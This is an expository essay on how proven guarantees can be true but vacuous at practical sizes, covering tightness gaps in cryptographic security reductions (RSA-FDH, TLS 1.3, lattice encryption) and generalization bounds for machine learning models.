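# Loose security reductions, vacuous generalization bounds, and what a proven guarantee says about a trained model at its real size

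## How a proven guarantee can be true and say nothing

Researchers in cryptography and machine learning theory prove theorems that limit how badly a system can fail. A cryptographer might prove that breaking an encryption scheme takes at least a certain amount of computation, if some mathematical problem is as hard as it seems. A learning theorist might prove that a trained model's error rate on new data is at most a certain value. Each result is a guarantee, meaning a proven statement that some quantity stays within a stated limit under stated assumptions.

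A proven guarantee of this kind is an inequality that depends on sizes, such as the length of a key, the number of messages a user sends, the number of training examples, or the number of parameters in a network. The proof covers all sizes, but at the sizes of a real system, the inequality may set a limit that every system meets. For example, an error rate can never exceed 1, so a theorem that puts a model's error rate below 2.3 is true of any model, including one that nobody has trained. Researchers call such a guarantee vacuous.

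Cryptographers have argued for decades about what their proofs are worth in practice. Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, held that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to the security of public-key systems and often leads to misleading papers. The problem is acute in learning theory because modern networks are so large. The classic measures of complexity grow with the number of parameters and often give trivial limits for today's language models, as Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Which proven guarantees about a trained AI system's behaviour are informative at the size people actually use? How far does cryptographers' experience with loose proofs apply to these guarantees?

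### Valid, non-vacuous, informative

A guarantee is valid for a system if the proof is correct and its assumptions hold for that system. A guarantee can be invalid for reasons unrelated to size. In 2009 Lindell published a security proof for the procedure two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. Nine years later Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, trace the failure to a difference between the procedure Lindell analyzed and the one real devices use. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with an x- and a y-coordinate. In Lindell's version they then check both coordinates, but real devices check only the x-coordinates. An intruder could therefore change the y-coordinates undetected, and learned the key one time in four.

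A valid guarantee is non-vacuous if its limit, at the sizes in use, beats what holds trivially or beats some named baseline. One and the same theorem can pass this test at one size and fail it at another. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, gives a formula that shows it well. A message authentication code is a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a secret key, so that the recipient can detect forgeries. The CBC MAC computes the tag with a block cipher, a keyed function that scrambles data in blocks of fixed length. Suppose the blocks are 64 bits long, and a forger has seen q correctly tagged messages of b blocks each. The forger's chance of producing a valid tag for a new message is then at most

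ε + (3q²b² + 1) / 2⁶⁴

where ε is the chance of telling the cipher apart from a random function. Leave ε aside and take messages of 1,024 blocks, or 8 kilobytes. After about two thousand messages the limit is below one in a million. After about two million it is 0.75, and after about four million it is 3, which is no limit on a probability at all.

In the vacuous range, we don't know whether the code is secure. Bellare compares the theorem with an attack by Preneel and van Oorschot, which breaks the code once a user has tagged around 2³² (about four billion) messages. For messages of this length, the theorem guarantees nothing between four million and four billion tagged messages, but that attack doesn't break the code there either.

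The limit of 0.75 on the probability of forgery is non-vacuous because it is below 1. But it guarantees only that forgers fail at least a quarter of the time, and nobody would rely on that to protect payments. A guarantee is informative only if it bounds the right quantity tightly enough to change a decision. That depends on who is deciding and what is at stake, so a mathematician can establish that a guarantee is true and non-vacuous without settling whether it is informative.

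### Attacks, reductions and bits of security

Cryptographers treat an attack as a program, the adversary, that plays a game against the scheme. To win, it may have to recover a key, forge a tag, or tell which of two messages a ciphertext hides. Cryptographers describe an adversary by its running time and its success probability, which is the chance that it wins.

For most schemes, nobody knows how to prove outright that every successful attack is slow. Cryptographers instead prove security on the assumption that some other problem is hard, usually one that experts have tried and failed to solve efficiently, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. They construct a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solver for the hard problem. Bellare describes it as a "wrapper" around the attacker's program. If no efficient solver exists, then no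 efficient attack exists either.

How much a reduction proves depends on how efficiently the solver uses the attack. The solver may have to run the attack many times, or it may succeed far less often than the attack does. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) calls a reduction tight when the solver takes hardly longer than the attack and succeeds almost as often. Multiplicative factors between their running times or success rates make the reduction looser. The tightness gap is the overall factor by which the solver is less efficient than the attack.

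Cryptographers compare attacks that trade running time against success probability by dividing the first by the second. *Computational-Statistical Bit-Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) defines a scheme as having n bits of security, for tasks like finding a key, if this ratio is at least 2ⁿ for every adversary. The definition is modeled on brute-force search. Trying one key out of 2ⁿ takes one step and succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, and trying half of them takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps and succeeds with probability 1/2, so the ratio is 2ⁿ in both cases. Yes-or-no games need a more careful definition, because a coin toss already wins half of them. *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives* (Micciancio and Walter, 2018) proposed one that covers both kinds of task.

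Suppose that solving a hard problem takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps and that the reduction loses a factor of 2⁶⁰. An attack that takes C steps then yields a solver that takes 2⁶⁰ × C steps. That total must be at least 2¹²⁸, so the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁶⁸ steps, even if the scheme is stronger.

LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as a "Computationally Infeasible" Attack?* puts the price of one clock cycle on a rented processor at about 2⁻⁴⁸ dollars, based on October 2018 cloud prices. If each step takes one cycle, 2⁶⁸ steps cost 2²⁰ dollars, or about a million. The same table gives no serious price for 2¹²⁸ cycles. A proven minimum attack cost of a million dollars is non-vacuous, and it might be enough to protect holiday photographs from a neighbour, but it would not be enough for a government's military secrets.

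If the reduction loses 2¹³⁰ instead, C must be at least 2⁻², a quarter of a step. Every program takes at least one step, so the guarantee is true of any scheme, including a broken one. An attack that ran in a second on a laptop would take about 2³² steps, and the reduction would turn it into a solver that takes 2¹⁶² steps. This wouldn't contradict the assumption that the problem is hard, because existing solvers are already faster. That doesn't mean such an attack exists, only that the proof gives no reason to rule it out.

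### Asymptotic and concrete statements

Many theorems in cryptography are asymptotic, which means they describe what happens as a size grows without limit. A concrete statement instead gives numbers at one size. In the asymptotic style, a scheme is secure if every adversary that runs in polynomial time has a negligible chance of winning. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length n. A negligible probability eventually falls below 1 divided by any given power of n.

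The terms "polynomial" and "negligible" leave out constants and exponents. LibreTexts notes that an algorithm taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, while one taking n raised to the power log log log n does not. At n = 128, the first needs 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ steps and the second, with logarithms to base 2, needs about 1,400. Similarly, a success chance of 2 to the power −n/100 is negligible by definition, but at n = 128 it is 41 percent.

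There are still decent reasons to work asymptotically. A polynomial-time procedure repeated a polynomial number of times is still polynomial, so proofs can be combined without tracking exact running times. The lecture slides *Relaxing Security* describe a scheme on which the best adversary gains an advantage of only 2⁻⁴⁰ after 2¹²⁰ steps, then switch to asymptotic notation because what counts as a "step" depends on the machine. Theorists can add that anyone who wants the numbers can extract them from the proof. Bellare grants this but thinks it hides the important work of improving the reductions until the numbers are good.

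The Blum-Blum-Shub generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of random-looking bits. It repeatedly squares a number modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes, and outputs the last few bits of each result. Its security rests on the difficulty of factoring N. The asymptotic theorem allows O(log log N) output bits per squaring, where the O means "up to some constant factor". Because that constant could as well be 0.01 as 1, the theorem doesn't show how many bits are safe for an N of a given size. According to Koblitz and Menezes, people nevertheless took it to mean that 9 bits per squaring were safe for a 768-bit N, for which log log N is about 9.6.

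Sidorenko and Schoenmakers (2005), in *Concrete Security of the Blum-Blum-Shub Pseudorandom Generator*, worked out the constants in the generator's security guarantee. They assumed a specific running time for factoring, extrapolated from the best results of the time, and calculated how long an adversary must run to tell the output from true randomness. For a 768-bit modulus, 9 bits per squaring, about a million bits of output and an adversary with an advantage of one half, the formula they derive from the original proof by Alexi and colleagues guarantees security against adversaries that run for at most about 2⁻¹⁹⁰ clock cycles. Their own reduction is more efficient, but its formula subtracts one term from another and gives a negative running time at these settings.

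The same theorem gives a useful guarantee when N is larger. To hold off an adversary for 2¹⁰⁰ cycles while producing the same amount of output, Sidorenko and Schoenmakers recommend a 6,800-bit N and 5 bits of output per squaring. They concede that the generator is then quite slow.

### Loss and generalization

In machine learning, the quantity to limit is a loss, a number that scores how badly a model does on one example. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average over many examples is the error rate. The average over the examples the model learned from is the training loss, which anyone with the data can compute. Users care about the expected loss, the average over all new examples that might come up. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) defines the generalization error as the expected loss minus the training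 loss. A model that has memorized its examples may have a training loss of zero and still do badly on everything else.

Nobody can compute the expected loss directly, so theorists bound it. They assume that the training examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and that new examples will come from it too. Under a generalization bound, the expected loss is at most the training loss plus a complexity term, which grows with the number of models that training could have chosen. A training set can be unrepresentative by chance, so the bound comes with a confidence level. A 95 percent level means that if training sets were drawn repeatedly, the bound would hold for at least 95 percent of them.

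Suppose a network gets 10 percent of its training examples wrong and the complexity term is 2.2. The bound on its error rate is then 2.3. The confidence level adds nothing, because an error rate can't exceed 1, so we know without any data that it is below 2.3.

Whether a proven limit is informative depends on the scale of the loss, though. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm, in bits, of the probability the model gave to the word or word-piece that came next. Uniform guessing among 50,000 candidates scores about 15.6 bits, so a proven limit of 2.3 bits would be a strong result.

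Whether a bound is informative also depends on the baseline. For a classifier that sorts pictures into ten equally common kinds, random guessing is wrong 90 percent of the time. An upper bound of 0.95 on the error rate is below the trivial limit of 1 but still worse than guessing. A bound of 0.88 is better than both, but it still gives nobody a reason to use the classifier. Zhu and colleagues use a harder baseline. They prove lower limits on the accuracy of language models after further training and compare them with the same model's accuracy before that training.

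Asymptotic statements are common in this field too. Simeone and Romano describe bounds on the generalization error that shrink to zero, for suitable training methods, as the training set grows without limit. That is a good reason to expect more data to help, but one must calculate separately whether the bound is 0.05 or 5 for the data actually available.

Even a tight bound may concern the wrong quantity. Generalization bounds limit average error, and Simeone and Romano stress that they give no usable measure of uncertainty for an individual input. A hospital could have a valid bound of 2 percent on a model's expected error and still not know how uncertain the model's prediction is for a particular scan. If the scans come from a new machine, unlike any that supplied the training data, the bound no longer applies even to the average.

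## The tightness gap in a security reduction

The losses of 2⁶⁰ and 2¹³⁰ in the examples above were round numbers chosen for illustration. To find the loss in a real proof, cryptographers compare the attack, which runs for time T and succeeds with probability ε, with the solver built from it, which runs for time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as

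(T′ × ε) / (T × ε′)

T′/T is how many times longer the solver takes than the attack, and ε/ε′ is how many times more often the attack succeeds than the solver. If the solver takes four times as long and succeeds a thousandth as often, the gap is 4 × 1,000 = 4,000, or about 2¹², which reduces the scheme's proven security by 12 bits.

The gap usually grows with the number of messages people sign, the number of users, or how much computing the attacker does. The same theorem can therefore give a good guarantee for a firm with fifty employees but none for a web browser with a billion users.

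### Where the efficiency goes

Much of the loss comes from guessing. The solver receives one instance of the hard problem, called the challenge, and must plant it in the game so that a successful attack reveals the answer. But the attacker chooses which user to target. Suppose there are n users and the solver plants the challenge in one user's public key. If the keys all look alike, a successful attack targets that user only one time in n. The solver takes about as long as the attack but succeeds n times less often, so the gap is n. With a billion users, this lowers the proven security by about 30 bits.

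Hybrid arguments lose efficiency in a similar way. Suppose an attacker sees q encrypted messages and tries to tell which of two lists they came from, while the hardness assumption covers only one message at a time. The proof uses a chain of games that starts with every message from the first list and, at each step, swaps one more message for its counterpart in the second. If an attack tells the two ends of the chain apart with advantage ε, its average advantage between neighbouring games is ε/q. The solver picks a step at random and plants the challenge there, so the gap is a factor of q. For a server that encrypts 2⁴⁰ messages, the guarantee loses 40 bits of security.

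Some reductions have to run the attack more than once. The standard example is the reduction for Schnorr signatures, which rest on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. One forgery doesn't reveal the secret key, but two forgeries based on the same hash query, with different answers to it, give two equations that do. The solver runs the forger to the end, rewinds it to the hash query behind the forgery, supplies a different answer and runs it again. If the forger makes q hash queries and succeeds with probability ε, it will forge on that same query again with probability about ε/q. The solver therefore succeeds with probability about ε²/q in twice the time, so the gap is about 2q/ε, which grows as ε shrinks. For 2⁶⁰ queries and a success probability of 2⁻¹⁰, the gap is 2⁷¹.

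Amplification also adds to the running time. An attack on a yes-or-no game may answer correctly only slightly more often than a coin toss, with probability 1/2 + δ. To get a reliable answer, the solver has to run the attack on many randomly disguised forms of the same question and take a majority vote. This requires about 1/δ² runs, or about a million if δ is one in a thousand.

These losses multiply. Suppose an adversary can distinguish a million output bits of the Blum-Blum-Shub generator from random bits with an advantage of one half. A hybrid argument then gives an advantage of about one in two million on a single bit. A majority vote then takes about four trillion runs, and the proof has further losses. This is why the proven limit for a 768-bit modulus is far below a single clock cycle. Koblitz and Menezes (2006) compare the asymptotic and concrete estimates for the generator in *Another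 look at "provable security". II*. They later wrote that standards bodies generally ignore the tightness gap when recommending key sizes, and gave this generator as one example.

The designers of QUAD, a stream cipher, also relied on a loose proof, which assumes that quadratic equations in many variables are hard to solve. Yang and colleagues examined three sets of parameters for which the designers had given timings. According to Koblitz and Menezes, they broke the cipher at one setting, solved the underlying equations at another, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing at the third.

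When a solver repeats a step many times, an error becomes more likely. *Verifying Solutions to LWE with Implications for Concrete Security* (Sarkar and Singha, 2019) analyzes an extreme case in Regev's reduction for lattice encryption, where the solver applies one statistical test 3n⁶ times in a lattice of dimension n and a single wrong result makes the run fail. With the test's original cut-off, the tightness gap became even somewhat meaningful only when n reached about 400,000. A better cut-off, together with the noise levels that practical schemes use, made the errors negligible at dimensions as small as 100.

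Theorists can also miscalculate the gap. One hash-based signature scheme, WOTS-PRF, applies a keyed function repeatedly along a chain, and its proof loses a factor of κ⁶³ at a typical setting, where κ is the largest number of keys under which the function sends the same input to the same output. The designers argued that κ is at most 2, which would make the loss at most 2⁶³. Koblitz and Menezes report that κ should be about 98 for a random function on 256-bit strings, which makes the loss about 2⁴¹⁶.

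### RSA full-domain-hash signatures

An RSA key has a modulus N, the product of two large primes, and two exponents e and d. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, modulo N, gives the number back. The owner publishes N and e and keeps d secret. Anyone can compute xᵉ mod N, but recovering x from it is called inverting RSA, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that without d or the prime factors of N.

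To sign a message M with the full-domain-hash scheme (FDH), the key owner computes a hash H(M), which can be any number in the full range of the RSA function, and raises it to the power d. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and comparing the result with H(M). The security proof treats H as a random oracle, a perfectly random function that a forger can evaluate only by asking for its values. In the reduction, the solver supplies those values, so it can embed the challenge in them.

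The challenge is a random number y, and the solver must find yᵈ. In *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, Bellare and Rogaway (1996) calculated the loss of the original reduction, which works by guessing. The solver answers one randomly chosen hash query with y and each of the others with rᵉ, picking a new random r each time. The signature on each of those other messages is its r, which the solver knows without using d. A forgery on the message whose hash is y gives the solver yᵈ, but the forger will usually pick a different message. The solver's success probability is therefore lower than the forger's by a factor of q_hash + q_sig, the number of hash queries plus the number of signatures the forger obtains.

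Bellare and Rogaway consider a forger that computes 2⁶⁰ hashes and sees 2³⁰ signatures. If the chance of inverting RSA in the time available is 2⁻⁶¹, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of forgery is at most one half. Like the limit of 0.75 for the CBC MAC, this bound is non-vacuous but useless.

Coron's *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* gives a better reduction for the same scheme. The solver puts the challenge y into many hash values. It answers each hash query with rᵉ with probability p, and otherwise with y × rᵉ. Both answers look uniformly random, so the forger can't tell them apart. A forgery on a message whose hash is y × rᵉ equals yᵈ × r, and dividing by r gives yᵈ.

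The catch is that the solver can't sign those messages itself. If the forger asks for q signatures, the solver can supply all of them with probability p^q, and the forgery then lands on a planted challenge with probability 1 − p. Its chance of turning a forgery into a solution is therefore

p^q × (1 − p)

A larger p makes the reduction more likely to answer every signature request but less likely to be able to use the forgery. The product is largest at p = q/(q + 1), which plants the challenge in one hash value out of every q + 1. For large q the product is then about 1/(2.718 × q), so the loss no longer depends on the number of hashes. In Bellare and Rogaway's example, the loss drops from 2⁶⁰ to about 2³¹, and the upper bound on the probability of forgery drops from one half to about one in 800 million.

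Coron points out that a signer can refuse to sign more than 2²⁰ or 2³⁰ messages, while only the forger's computing power limits the number of hashes. Stopping at 2²⁰ signatures reduces the loss to about 2²¹.

The other way to compensate for a loss is to use a longer modulus. Bellare and Rogaway assume that inverting RSA takes time proportional to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

which is the estimated cost of the best factoring method. They compare FDH with their own probabilistic signature scheme (PSS), which mixes fresh random bits into the hash and has a tight reduction. To match the guarantee that PSS gives with a 1,024-bit modulus, FDH needs 3,447 bits under the original reduction. Putting Coron's loss into the same formula gives about 2,100 bits.

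| Scheme and reduction | Factor lost | Proven limit on forgery if inverting RSA has probability 2⁻⁶¹ | Modulus for equal guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDH, original | 2⁶⁰ | 1/2 | 3,447 bits |
| FDH, Coron | about 2³¹ | about 2⁻³⁰ | about 2,100 bits |
| PSS | about 1 | about 2⁻⁶¹ | 1,024 bits |

Signing time grows roughly as the cube of the modulus length, so signing with 3,447 bits takes about 38 times as long as with 1,024 bits, and signing with 2,100 bits takes about nine times as long. In *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited*, Kakvi and Kiltz use newer key-size recommendations and a target of 80 bits of security. They put the modulus at 2,432 bits under Coron's reduction, compared with 1,248 bits if the reduction were tight.

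In 2002, Coron published a proof that every reduction from inverting RSA to forging FDH signatures must lose a factor of about q_sig. Ten years later, Kakvi and Kiltz found a gap in the proof. The proof assumes that the solver gives the forger a genuine RSA key, under which each message has exactly one valid signature, but a solver might instead use a fake key that looks genuine.

Their own reduction does this. In the fake key, e divides (P − 1)(Q − 1), where P and Q are the prime factors of N. Raising to the power e then sends many numbers to the same result, so each message has many valid signatures. The solver prepares one signature for every message. The forger's signature probably differs from the one the solver prepared, which gives the solver two numbers with the same e-th power. No such pair exists under a genuine key. A successful forger would therefore let the solver tell fake keys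 from genuine ones, which the proof assumes is infeasible.

This reduction is tight, but it needs the Φ-Hiding assumption, which dates from 1999 and is stronger than assuming that RSA is hard to invert. According to Kakvi and Kiltz, nobody knows how to break Φ-Hiding at the relevant sizes without first factoring N. The reduction covers the small exponents common in practice, such as 3 and 65,537. Kakvi and Kiltz left open whether a tight reduction exists for exponents between N^(1/4) and N.

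The scheme stayed the same throughout. With 2³⁰ signatures and a 1,248-bit modulus, the proven security of FDH is about 50 bits if we assume only that inverting RSA is hard, and about 80 bits if we also assume Φ-Hiding. A large gap may therefore come from the proof technique or the choice of assumption. Cryptographers disagree about how much confidence a loose proof deserves in the meantime.

### Users and sessions

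Sometimes the loss corresponds to a real attack. Koblitz and Menezes describe one on message authentication codes with many users. The attacker obtains a tag on the same message from each of n users, then tries possible keys and compares each result with all n tags. This finds some user's key about n times as fast as the best generic attack finds a particular user's key. The natural reduction from one user to many loses a factor of n, so for these codes no proof can remove the loss unless the scheme changes.

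TLS 1.3, which protects most web connections, is subject to loss on a much larger scale. In its main mode, a browser and a server use Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Each chooses a secret number, sends the other a value computed from it, and combines its own secret with the value it receives. Both arrive at the same key. An attacker can interfere with huge numbers of runs of the protocol, called sessions, and decide later which one to attack.

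In *Tighter Proofs for the SIGMA and TLS 1.3 Key Exchange Protocols*, Davis and Günther judge that earlier reductions for TLS 1.3 and the related SIGMA family of protocols were so loose in the number of users or sessions that they gave no guarantee at practical parameters.

A rough calculation shows how a guarantee can become vacuous as the number of sessions grows. Suppose an attacker performs 2⁸⁰ steps against a 256-bit elliptic curve. Generic methods, which use only the curve's addition rule, then find a discrete logarithm with probability of about 2⁻⁹⁶. Suppose also that the reduction loses a factor of S² because it must guess both the browser's session and the matching server session among S sessions in total. With a million sessions, the proven limit on the attacker's success is about 2⁻⁵⁶, which is still a strong guarantee. With a trillion sessions, it is about 2⁻¹⁶, or one in 65,000.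 At 2⁴⁸ sessions, the limit reaches 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. Four billion browsers reach that total after about 65,000 connections each.

The new reductions are tight, so in this example the limit would stay near 2⁻⁹⁶ regardless of the number of sessions. Davis and Günther conclude that the protocols achieve their intended security level at standard curve sizes. They adapted techniques from *Highly Efficient Key Exchange Protocols with Optimal Tightness* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and colleagues, 2019), whose reductions for protocols like the Signal messenger's lose only a factor equal to the number of users. The main idea resembles Coron's, in that the solver puts a freshly disguised copy of the challenge in many sessions so it doesn't have to guess which session the attacker will choose.

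Here too the tighter proof needs a stronger assumption. Davis and Günther rely on the strong Diffie-Hellman problem, in which the solver must compute the shared key but may also test whether a candidate answer is correct. These tests could make the problem easier, but Davis and Günther prove that it is as hard as computing discrete logarithms in the generic group model, where an attacker can add points on the curve but can't use their coordinates. Koblitz and Menezes distrust this model because the Bluetooth attack exploited the kind of coordinate detail it leaves out. Still, an assumption that people can study directly is a better basis for a decision than a bound that is vacuous at the size of the web.

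Standards bodies sometimes act on concerns about tightness, though not always where the loss is largest. Galbraith, Malone-Lee and Smart gave a tight reduction showing that Schnorr signatures are as secure with many users as with one. Thirteen years later, Bernstein found a flaw in it and showed that the result could be restored if signers include their public key in the hash. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which was standardizing the signatures at the time, made this mandatory. Koblitz and Menezes find the decision peculiar because the known reductions for a single user were already very loose, and the new rule did not tighten them.

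### What a proof checker certifies

Security proofs are long, and many published ones contain mistakes, so researchers increasingly have computers check them. A machine-checked proof is strong evidence that the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, but it doesn't show that those definitions describe the real system. As Davis, Diemert and colleagues explain, TLS 1.3 has a second mode in which two parties authenticate each other with a key they already share. Researchers had analyzed this mode by hand and with automated tools when Drucker and Gueron discovered an attack in 2019 that let an intruder mislead a client about whom it was talking to.

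A machine-checked theorem can also be extremely loose. Affeldt, Nowak and Yamada used the proof assistant Coq to verify the security of a Blum-Blum-Shub implementation for smartcards, down to the assembly code. That rules out many programming errors, but it doesn't make the reduction tighter. A card that used a 768-bit modulus and output 9 bits per squaring would still have no useful concrete guarantee.

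Some projects don't calculate the loss. Koblitz and Menezes note that Bhargavan and colleagues verified an implementation of TLS 1.2, about 5,000 lines of code, without deriving concrete security bounds. In 2006 Blanchet and Pointcheval used an automated prover to reconstruct a proof for full-domain-hash signatures. The resulting proof had a loss that depended on the number of hash queries, and Koblitz and Menezes thought it unclear whether anyone could modify the prover to find Coron's improvement.

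Newer tools keep better accounts. Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues (2026) built Hopscotch, a framework for checking security proofs in the proof assistant Lean. A proof in Hopscotch is a chain of games like the one in a hybrid argument, and the software counts how often the chain relies on each assumption. A general theorem, itself checked in Lean, then gives the bound

advantage of the attack ≤ sum over all assumptions of (number of uses × advantage of the solver)

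A hybrid argument with q steps that each use the same assumption therefore contributes an explicit factor of q to the loss. The framework handles chains whose length depends on the key size or the number of queries, where this kind of loss matters most.

Hopscotch doesn't measure the solvers' running time, and Dziembowski and colleagues say that most other tools don't either. Lean has no built-in notion of running time. Adding one would require fixing a model of computation and expressing every attack and reduction in it, which Dziembowski and colleagues consider impractical for now. A solver that took 2⁸⁰ extra steps would therefore pass the same check as one that took ten. Hopscotch accounts for ε/ε′, the loss in success probability, but users must work out T′/T by inspecting the reductions in the proof.

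## Lattice encryption at the sizes actually deployed

Lattice encryption has an enormous tightness gap, nearly all of it in the solver's running time, which Hopscotch doesn't measure. The gap matters because lattice schemes are replacing RSA and elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. The most widely used of the new standards, ML-KEM (formerly Kyber), lets two parties agree on a secret key. Its security rests on a version of learning with errors (LWE). Regev introduced LWE in 2005 and proved that it is as hard as a well-studied lattice problem. His proof is correct but guarantees nothing at the sizes used in practice.

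### Noisy equations and short vectors

An LWE secret is a list of n whole numbers modulo q. For example, with n = 2 and q = 17, the secret could be (3, 5). Equations in the secret are public, but each has a small random error added to its right-hand side. With coefficients (2, 4), the exact result is 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26, which is 9 modulo 17, and an error of 1 turns it into 10. With coefficients (7, 1), the exact result is again 9, and an error of −1 turns it into 8. The problem is to find the secret from many such equations. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would solve it from about n equations. With them, each elimination step adds and multiplies the errors until they are too large for the secret to be recovered. Encryption schemes usually rely on the decision version of the problem, in which the solver only has to tell noisy equations from equations with random right-hand sides.

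A lattice is the set of all sums of whole-number multiples of n basis vectors. The same lattice has many bases, and a basis of long, nearly parallel vectors gives little information about where the short lattice vectors are. The shortest independent vectors problem (SIVP) is to find n short, linearly independent lattice vectors, given a basis. Let λₙ be the smallest length such that n linearly independent lattice vectors have length at most λₙ. In the approximate version, the vectors may be as long as γ × λₙ, so a larger approximation factor γ makes the problem easier.

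*Beyond LWE* (2026) states Regev's theorem for noise of relative size α, which has width αq. If αq exceeds 2√n, an efficient algorithm for LWE yields an efficient quantum algorithm for SIVP with γ of about n/α. The LWE algorithm only has to work on random instances, but the resulting SIVP algorithm works on every lattice, including the hardest, so researchers call this a worst-case to average-case reduction.

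One reason cryptographers wanted a worst-case-to-average-case reduction was the failure of Merkle and Hellman's knapsack encryption scheme, which *Another Look at Tightness II* (Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues, 2016) recounts. People trusted the scheme because the general knapsack problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But its keys turned out to be easy instances of that problem, and Shamir, Brickell and others broke the scheme within a few years. Regev's theorem rules out that kind of failure asymptotically, although the problem it rests on, SIVP, is probably not NP-hard at the approximation factors the theorem needs.

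### How the lattice solver uses an attack

*Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions* (Gärtner, 2023) follows the reduction with explicit counts. Suppose an attack on the encryption scheme runs for time T and succeeds with advantage ε.

The solver first makes the attack reliable by running it about n/ε times on encryptions built from the equations the solver has to judge. The resulting distinguisher is almost never wrong, but each judgement uses N equations, where N is about n²/ε.

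The solver can then use the distinguisher to recover the secret one number at a time. To test the guess that the first number is k, the solver adds a random r to the first coefficient of each equation and r × k to the right-hand side. If the guess is right, the new equations still fit the secret, but if it is wrong, the right-hand sides become completely random, which the distinguisher can detect. With n numbers and q possible values for each, this takes up to nq calls.

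The equations derived from a lattice problem have an unknown amount of noise, but the attack works only at the scheme's noise level. The solver therefore adds noise in 10N different amounts and tries each n times. One amount will be close enough, and a statistical test picks out the correct secret. This multiplies the number of calls to the attack by 10nN.

To solve SIVP, the solver generates lattice vectors so long that they are easy to find, then shortens them over 3n rounds. The vectors from one round supply the noisy equations for the next, and a quantum computation turns the recovered secrets into new vectors, typically less than half as long. Each round must produce nN vectors so that the next has enough equations, and each vector takes n calls, so the 3n rounds contribute another factor of 3n³N.

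Multiplying everything together, and leaving out constants, Gärtner finds that the solver takes time

q × n¹⁰ × T / ε³

The cube of 1/ε contributes most to the looseness of the reduction. One factor of 1/ε comes from repeating the attack until it is reliable. The other two come from N, because the solver tries about N noise levels and must also produce about N vectors for every round.

A scheme with 128 bits of security must withstand every attack whose running time T divided by its advantage ε is below 2¹²⁸. Such an attack might run for almost 2¹²⁸ steps and always succeed, or take one step and succeed with an advantage of just over 2⁻¹²⁸. T/ε³ is about 2¹²⁸ for the first attack and about 2³⁸⁴ for the second. The guarantee has to hold for both, so the second attack determines how large the scheme must be.

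### The gap at dimension 1,024

Chatterjee and colleagues had put numbers into Regev's original proof seven years earlier. For n = 1,024, the modulus q = n² from Regev's scheme, and an attack with an advantage of about 2⁻¹²⁸, they found that the solver must call the attack about 2⁵⁰⁴ times. Sarkar and Singha noticed that this count left out the loop over amounts of noise. Including it multiplies the count by n², or 2²⁰, bringing the total to 2⁵²⁴.

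| Part of the reduction | Calls, without constants | At n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| From SIVP to sampling short lattice vectors | n³ | 2³⁰ |
| From sampling short vectors to finding LWE secrets | n⁶ | 2⁶⁰ |
| From finding LWE secrets to telling noisy equations from random ones with a small advantage | n^43.4 | 2⁴³⁴ |

The small advantage accounts for 384 of the 434 bits in the last row.

These figures assume that the statistical test on candidate secrets never fails. The dimension of 400,000 mentioned earlier comes from this test. The test subtracts the candidate's prediction from each right-hand side, converts the difference to an angle, and averages the cosines over n equations. The expected average is 0 for a wrong candidate and exp(−πα²) for the right one, which is at least 0.04 for every α below 1. Regev accepted a candidate if the average exceeded 0.02, a cut-off that works at all noise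 levels once n is large enough.

But 0.02 is so close to 0 that wrong candidates can pass by chance. The standard upper bound on the probability of an error is exp(−n/5000), which is 0.81 at n = 1,024, and the solver needs all of its 3n⁶ tests to be correct. Even at n = 350,000, the proven gap for this part of the reduction is about 2³²⁸⁰. At n = 400,000 it is about 2¹¹⁴, and nearly all of that comes from the number of calls.

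Practical schemes keep α at or below 1/√n, so the right candidate's expected average is close to 1. Sarkar and Singha therefore moved the cut-off to about 0.5, halfway between the two averages. The bound on the error probability becomes roughly exp(−n/8), or 2⁻¹⁸⁴ at n = 1,024, and the solver can safely run the test 3n⁶ times. This part of the loss came entirely from a constant that Regev had no reason to optimize.

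The remaining 2⁵²⁴ calls are still far too many. If someone found an attack that took 2¹²⁸ steps, the lattice solver built from it would take 2⁵²⁴ × 2¹²⁸ = 2⁶⁵² steps, far more than the best known lattice algorithms need. These are sieves, which collect a huge number of lattice vectors and combine them repeatedly to get shorter ones. Gärtner gives their running time in dimension n as about 2^(0.292n) on an ordinary computer and 2^(0.2563n) on a quantum computer, which is 2²⁹⁹ and 2²⁶² at n = 1,024. A solver that needed 2⁶⁵² steps would therefore not contradict what we believe about the hardness of lattice problems.

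Even that comparison flatters the reduction, because a sieve finds the shortest vector exactly, while the solver only has to approximate. With Regev's parameters γ is around n^1.5. Aggarwal, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time*, quote a rule of thumb for approximating the shortest vector to within a factor of nᵏ, which is a problem of similar difficulty. The best known algorithms take roughly

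2^(0.29n / (2k + 1))

steps. For k = 1.5 and n = 1,024, that is about 2⁷⁴.

Now suppose the attack is the best possible one, taking one step and always succeeding. The 384 bits due to the small advantage disappear, but the solver still makes about 2¹⁴⁰ calls, so it would be slower than algorithms we already have. The theorem therefore does not rule out an attack that breaks every key instantly at this dimension, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

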